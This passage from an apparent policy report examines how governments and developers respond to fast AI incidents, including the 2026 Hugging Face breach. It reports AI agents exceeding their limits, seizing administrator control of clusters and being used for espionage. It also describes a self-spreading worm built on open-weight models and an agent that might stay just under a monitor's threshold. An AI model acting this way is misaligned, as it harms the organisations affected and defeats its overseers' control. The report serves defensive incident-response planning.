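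Technical staff can judge an unfamiliar claim, an ability that a playbook cannot provide. Britain's cybersecurity agency, for example, was able to vouch for the cryptographic findings of December 2026. It did so only after a US briefing, so the case is little evidence of how quickly Britain would learn of a danger by itself.

China has fitted AI into an emergency system that it already used for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

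- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

In February 2025, China's new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention. That September, the national standards committee TC260 issued a response guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and applies the same four phases. It recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

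China therefore had a national framework for AI emergencies well before the 2026 breaches. An established system also helps in practice because officials already know who is responsible for what and how to mobilise resources. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules still mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They consider measures to prevent a catastrophe during a model's development "underdeveloped" and want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks.

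They give no example of officials using the new AI provisions in an emergency. A published plan cannot show whether TC260's guide will be as little used as CISA's playbook, or whether companies will follow it closely because they need to stay on good terms with regulators.

### Documents, resources or events

In the United States, events seem to have influenced officials most. Wasil and colleagues recommended an emergency unit in 2024, but the White House announced its task force only in October 2026, less than three months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. Gold Eagle followed a similar pattern, though the trigger was a new model's ability to hack rather than an actual breach.

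The federal key practices are the strongest evidence that documents have changed what governments do. NIST was already working on AI incident response in May, so it might have published guidance in 2026 even without the July breach. It also had its own cybersecurity guidance to build on, which must have saved time. But in May it planned to cover attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction, whereas the October practices concentrate on agents that exceed their limits during training and testing, as happened in July. The breach probably determined the subject and sped up the work, while the earlier documents supplied much of the content.

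Staff and money affect which changes last after attention moves elsewhere. CISA had a playbook and had met the companies before it lost a third of its workforce. It still worked on Gold Eagle, but it had no visible place in the task force announced in October. A fully staffed CISA could have given companies a familiar person to call, though nobody can show that it would have linked the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI sooner.

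Relying on events means somebody has to suffer the event first. It can also lead officials to start again instead of using what they have. On 12 November 2026, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Twenty-two months earlier, CISA had published a playbook for voluntary reports of AI incidents. If Congress lets the 2015 information-sharing law expire, companies will have less legal protection for making such reports than they had when the playbook came out.

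## Failures that spread faster than the protocol can act

Even a well-staffed government with a good playbook can act on an incident only after somebody has noticed and reported it. By then, a fast failure may have done most of its damage. The time from the start of a failure to its end can be divided into five intervals.

| Interval | What ends it | Example | Deadline in AI incident laws |
|---|---|---|---|
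| Undetected | Somebody notices the failure | A few days at Hugging Face | None |
| Tracing | Investigators know which model caused it and who runs it | Four days after Hugging Face's public notice | None |
| Notifying | The authorities know | At least 29 days for the Medicare breach | Mostly 24 hours to 15 days, for the few events that qualify |
| Deciding | Somebody with the power to act orders a response | Five and a half hours after OpenAI's alert of 19 July | None |
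| Containing | The harm stops | About a day for the GPT-4o rollback | None |

Legal deadlines govern only the notifying interval. Nothing in these laws sets a time for deciding what to do or for stopping the harm.

The intervals can overlap. A developer that controls its model can shut it down before telling anyone. The notice then mainly helps victims and other developers. Telling a government matters most when the developer cannot stop the failure alone, and current protocols are weakest in those cases.

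### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that a failure begins on one machine and its reach doubles every six hours, a rate chosen as an illustration and not a forecast. It would reach 16 machines after 24 hours and about 4,000 after 72 hours, the deadline in New York and Illinois. It would run out of machines long before California's 15-day deadline. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security service VirusTotal counted 5.1 million internet addresses running the programming language PHP in October 2026. A failure that doubled every six hours would reach that number in about five and a half days.

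While the failure is still doubling, cutting six hours from any stage of the response halves its final reach. But a shorter notification deadline may not save enough time. Suppose detection takes two days, tracing four, notification three, and decision and containment one each, which adds up to 11 days. If the developer told the government instantly, the response would still take eight days, and the failure would already have reached all 5.1 million addresses.

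The Hugging Face breach was fast, although it did not double like this because the agents concentrated on one company. Willison notes that the agents went from running code in one small part of the company's systems to administrator control of several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports about 17,600 agent actions over five days, 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July. Even if a 72-hour reporting deadline had started when the takeover began, a report could have arrived on time more than two days after the agents gained control.

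### Open-weight models

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that open-weight models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one device to the next. Nobody can recall these models. Matias and Zhang consider this more concerning than OpenAI's breach that summer because the worm adapted its strategy as it spread. The research demonstration does not establish how fast such a worm would spread across the internet or how well ordinary defences would stop it.

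Most of the arrangements in the state laws would fail in a real outbreak. The model's developer would have no logs of what the copies were doing and no accounts to block. If it never discovered the incident, its deadline would never start. It could publish a safer version, but whoever released the worm would have no reason to install it. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify open models with little oversight, so the copy that causes the harm may behave differently from the one the developer tested.

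Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that host, adapt and deploy a model. This could speed up detection, since a cloud company might notice strange traffic from its customers' machines when the developer could not. It would help less with containment, because a cloud company can disconnect its own customers but not a laptop in somebody's home.

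Keeping capable models closed would avoid the problem, but it would also take them away from defenders. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyse the July attack after hosted models refused, and it advises other organisations to choose and check one before they need it.

### Agents with many small deployers

According to Matias and Zhang, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly reached more than four million users.

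If a popular tool had a fault, each user might see one odd event and ignore it. Only somebody who collected reports from many users would see the pattern. The state laws require frontier developers to report, so a shop or clinic running an agent has no such duty and probably doesn't know whom to tell.

Agents belonging to different people can also influence each other. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and Moltbook is a social network for such agents. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sees "emergent coordination" on Moltbook in January 2026. People could tell their agents what to post, so it is hard to know how much of the coordination came from the agents. The example suggests that a failure of this kind could be contained by closing the agents' shared meeting place, which may be much easier than finding every agent that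 uses it.

Small deployers may also get protection later than large ones. In July 2026, after researchers found a critical flaw in the website software WordPress, the security company Wordfence gave its paying customers a firewall rule on the day the fix came out. It scheduled the same rule for free users 30 days later, on 16 August (*wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026).

### Misuse that the developer discovers

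In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on what it called the first known espionage campaign conducted largely by AI. In mid-September it had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

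Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It could do this because the spies were using its servers. It also had a clear interest in stopping them and little reason to feel at fault for the attack. This may be why it found the attack easier to report than companies have found misconduct by their own test models.

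Ten days is still much longer than a 13-hour takeover. Banning an account also stops only the users a developer has found, and they can return under other names or switch to an open-weight model, whose developer would not see them. Outside security researchers criticised Anthropic's report for omitting technical traces, such as server addresses, that other companies could have used to search their own networks.

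Because people directed the agents, a similar campaign would not count as a control incident today. A developer that followed the ten key practices exactly could therefore treat foreign espionage as outside the practices' scope.

### Harmful output on a platform

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. After an update in July 2025, it began posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. xAI later said the faulty code had been active for 16 hours.

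A more harmful episode began in late December 2025, when users asked Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January 2026 xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

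Detection and tracing took hardly any time in this case because the posts were public and carried Grok's name. X and xAI had the same owner, so nobody had to persuade another company to act. The companies were slow to decide, and at the estimated rate, each hour of delay meant roughly 11,000 more images. Under a duty to notify, regulators would have received only information they could already read in the news.

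Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January, before X introduced stricter limits. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The blocks were quick for governments and may have put pressure on the company, but each protected users in only one country and could not remove images that people had already copied.

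### Failures that cross borders

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how quickly a failure can become international, though it did not involve AI. The program, which locked computers' files and demanded payment, reached about 150 countries within days. On the first day, a researcher in Britain found what amounted to an off switch in its code and halted much of its spread. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many victims had not installed it.

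Chatham House, a British think tank, concludes from WannaCry that technical experts can cooperate directly when national politics would slow down diplomats. It proposes emergency lines between decision-makers and rapid-response teams drawn from the international network of AI safety institutes. For practical reasons, it would start with allied countries, which already share intelligence.

An allies-only team would have suited the Medicare breach, where an Australian official needed facts from an American company. It fits open-weight models less well. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used for its investigation, comes from a Chinese company, and the team would have no established contact there if a similar model caused an incident. A technical contact in China would be harder to arrange than another channel between governments that already talk every day, but probably more valuable.

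### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers released urgent fixes for two flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. AI tools had helped to expose the danger, but no AI model had escaped or misbehaved. Millions of copies of PHP were on machines the maintainers did not control, a problem that also arises with open-weight models.

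The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the first signs of one flaw to 2024. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, because every option risked breaking something else. Work stopped and started for months, which the foundation now calls "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same fault that day, and the repair became the team's top priority.

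The maintainers spent much of the next 71 days preparing other organisations. They publish PHP as source code, but most users get it from other suppliers, who each have to package a fix. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the team gave these suppliers the fix early under an embargo and helped adapt it for PHP versions the team no longer supported. OpenAI and the security company Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the team did not know. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect websites whose owners were slow to update.

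The secrecy failed in the last few days:

- **17 October:** Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers. It could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw.
- **20 October:** The flaws' official identification numbers began circulating online. Calif also published a demonstration video by mistake, and copies survived after it deleted the original. The maintainers moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.
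- **21 October:** Chainguard, a supplier that had received the repair in advance, published it more than six hours early. Attackers could then study the repair to work out the flaw while most users were still waiting for it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified releasing early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports did not hold up. Some evidence supports Lorenc. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as recording several more attempts from 02:00 UTC that day. But Amazon was unsure whether any of them would have worked on a real system, and the foundation had found no working attack among those circulating the previous evening. Releasing early protected Chainguard's customers a few hours sooner but increased the risk for everyone else.

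Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) called the process in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, until it broke down at the end. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, written nine days after the release, Whittaker (2026) judged that the embargo had largely held and probably saved many servers. He also thought the world had been lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

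Some attackers succeeded anyway. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported a surge of activity soon after the release. Researchers at the company Dream found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken over 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) gives the number as 24 firewalls and reports targets in four countries. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the maintainers had to correct an incomplete fix in November. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix.

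The coordination therefore achieved a good deal, but it depended on finding the flaw before attackers did. Developers responding to an AI agent that is already attacking somebody will not have 71 days to call cloud companies, so they will have to rely on existing contacts and agreements.

### Automatic shut-off rules

Letting software decide is the fastest option. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers for accidental failures, such as chain reactions among many agents. Like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash, they would act automatically and be easy to reset. If a breaker stopped working, the system should disconnect. For an AI system that is deliberately resisting control, he would instead have officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had verified that the danger was over.

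This distinction is hard to use in the first hours. METR and Redwood Research needed weeks to establish what most of OpenAI's agents had been trying to do. An automatic rule has to respond to what an agent does, such as connecting to a forbidden network, because nobody will know the agent's motives yet.

The main drawback of automatic stops is false alarms. A monitor that checks a million agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand would cause 1,000 mistaken stops every day. It therefore makes sense to let software automatically stop a single agent or test, but to require several independent warnings or a person's approval for anything wider. Gruetzemacher likewise thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down power or other critical infrastructure, where a false alarm could be catastrophic.

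A known threshold can also change behaviour. China introduced automatic halts across its stock market in January 2016 and suspended them within days, after investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. An agent that learned its threshold might stay just below it.

### Actions approved in advance

People can also decide how to respond before an emergency. When WordPress released its repair on 17 July 2026, it forced automatic updates on affected versions because the flaw was so severe. Website owners did not have to read a warning and choose to act, so they lost almost no time deciding. PHP's maintainers had no similar way to force updates, which helps explain why so many systems may stay vulnerable.

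A mistake in an emergency change can spread just as quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A developer could reduce this risk by sending an emergency change to a small group first, though even an hour's test gives a fast failure more time to spread.

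Chatham House suggests giving governments emergency powers that begin automatically when preset conditions are met. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to strict transparency and limits set by courts. This would shorten the time spent deciding whether to act, but somebody would still have to establish that the conditions had been met. If the condition were an attack by a particular company's model, the power would not have helped during the Hugging Face breach, because nobody could identify the company until a week after the attack had ended.

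Developers and deployers can do more about that problem by limiting in advance what an agent may do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. These limits work even if nobody is watching the agent, and they protect small deployers that could never run a response team. But agents will have to stop and ask more often, and customers may grant broad permissions to avoid the interruptions.

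### Contacts and draft agreements

A contact who answers at any hour is one of the cheaper remedies. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. After the July attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. A large developer or a national agency can easily afford the same. The PHP Foundation, which Whittaker describes as badly underfunded, would find it much harder, and a small business could not do it at all. Small organisations would need a shared national contact to call.

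Round-the-clock staff can save hours or days in notifying and deciding, but they cannot help with a failure nobody has detected. They also need the authority to act, so that decisions at night do not have to wait for a manager.

Chatham House also recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis. Its example is a US-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, which was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment. The example supports having a draft ready, but the problem was slow and countries had time to negotiate. An AI agreement would have to settle in advance who calls whom, what evidence they may share and who may order a shutdown, because nobody could negotiate those points in 13 hours.

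The PHP embargo is a more relevant test. The participants had agreed on a release time, and one of them ignored it when it thought the situation had changed. An agreement for AI incidents should therefore specify what happens after a leak, including who may bring the date forward and how the others will be told. It also needs a penalty for breaking the rules, such as losing early access to the next repair, although that would make the excluded company's customers less safe.

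### Resilience

If nobody can contain a failure in time, the remaining option is to make it do less damage. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience, and his examples include backup food and power supplies, physical off switches under human control, and hardware that refuses commands without a valid authorisation. He considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development. He also argues that officials will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know that hospitals and shops can cope with it.

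His framework is for catastrophes much worse than anything that happened in 2026. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of losing control, and the year's known breaches would probably all fall under the mildest, which they call "deviation". But the basic method is useful at that level too. Offline backups and separate networks would limit the damage from a worm running on an open-weight model, no matter who released the model or where the worm started.

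Resilience is expensive because everyone has to keep paying for it, including the many organisations that no failure will ever reach. People often neglect even the free measures, as the unrepaired PHP servers suggest. Resilience also protects machines better than people. A company can restore a wiped server from a backup, but a woman whose photograph Grok altered could not have prepared for it, and a backup would not remove the copies. For harm of that kind, the developer has to stop the model quickly.
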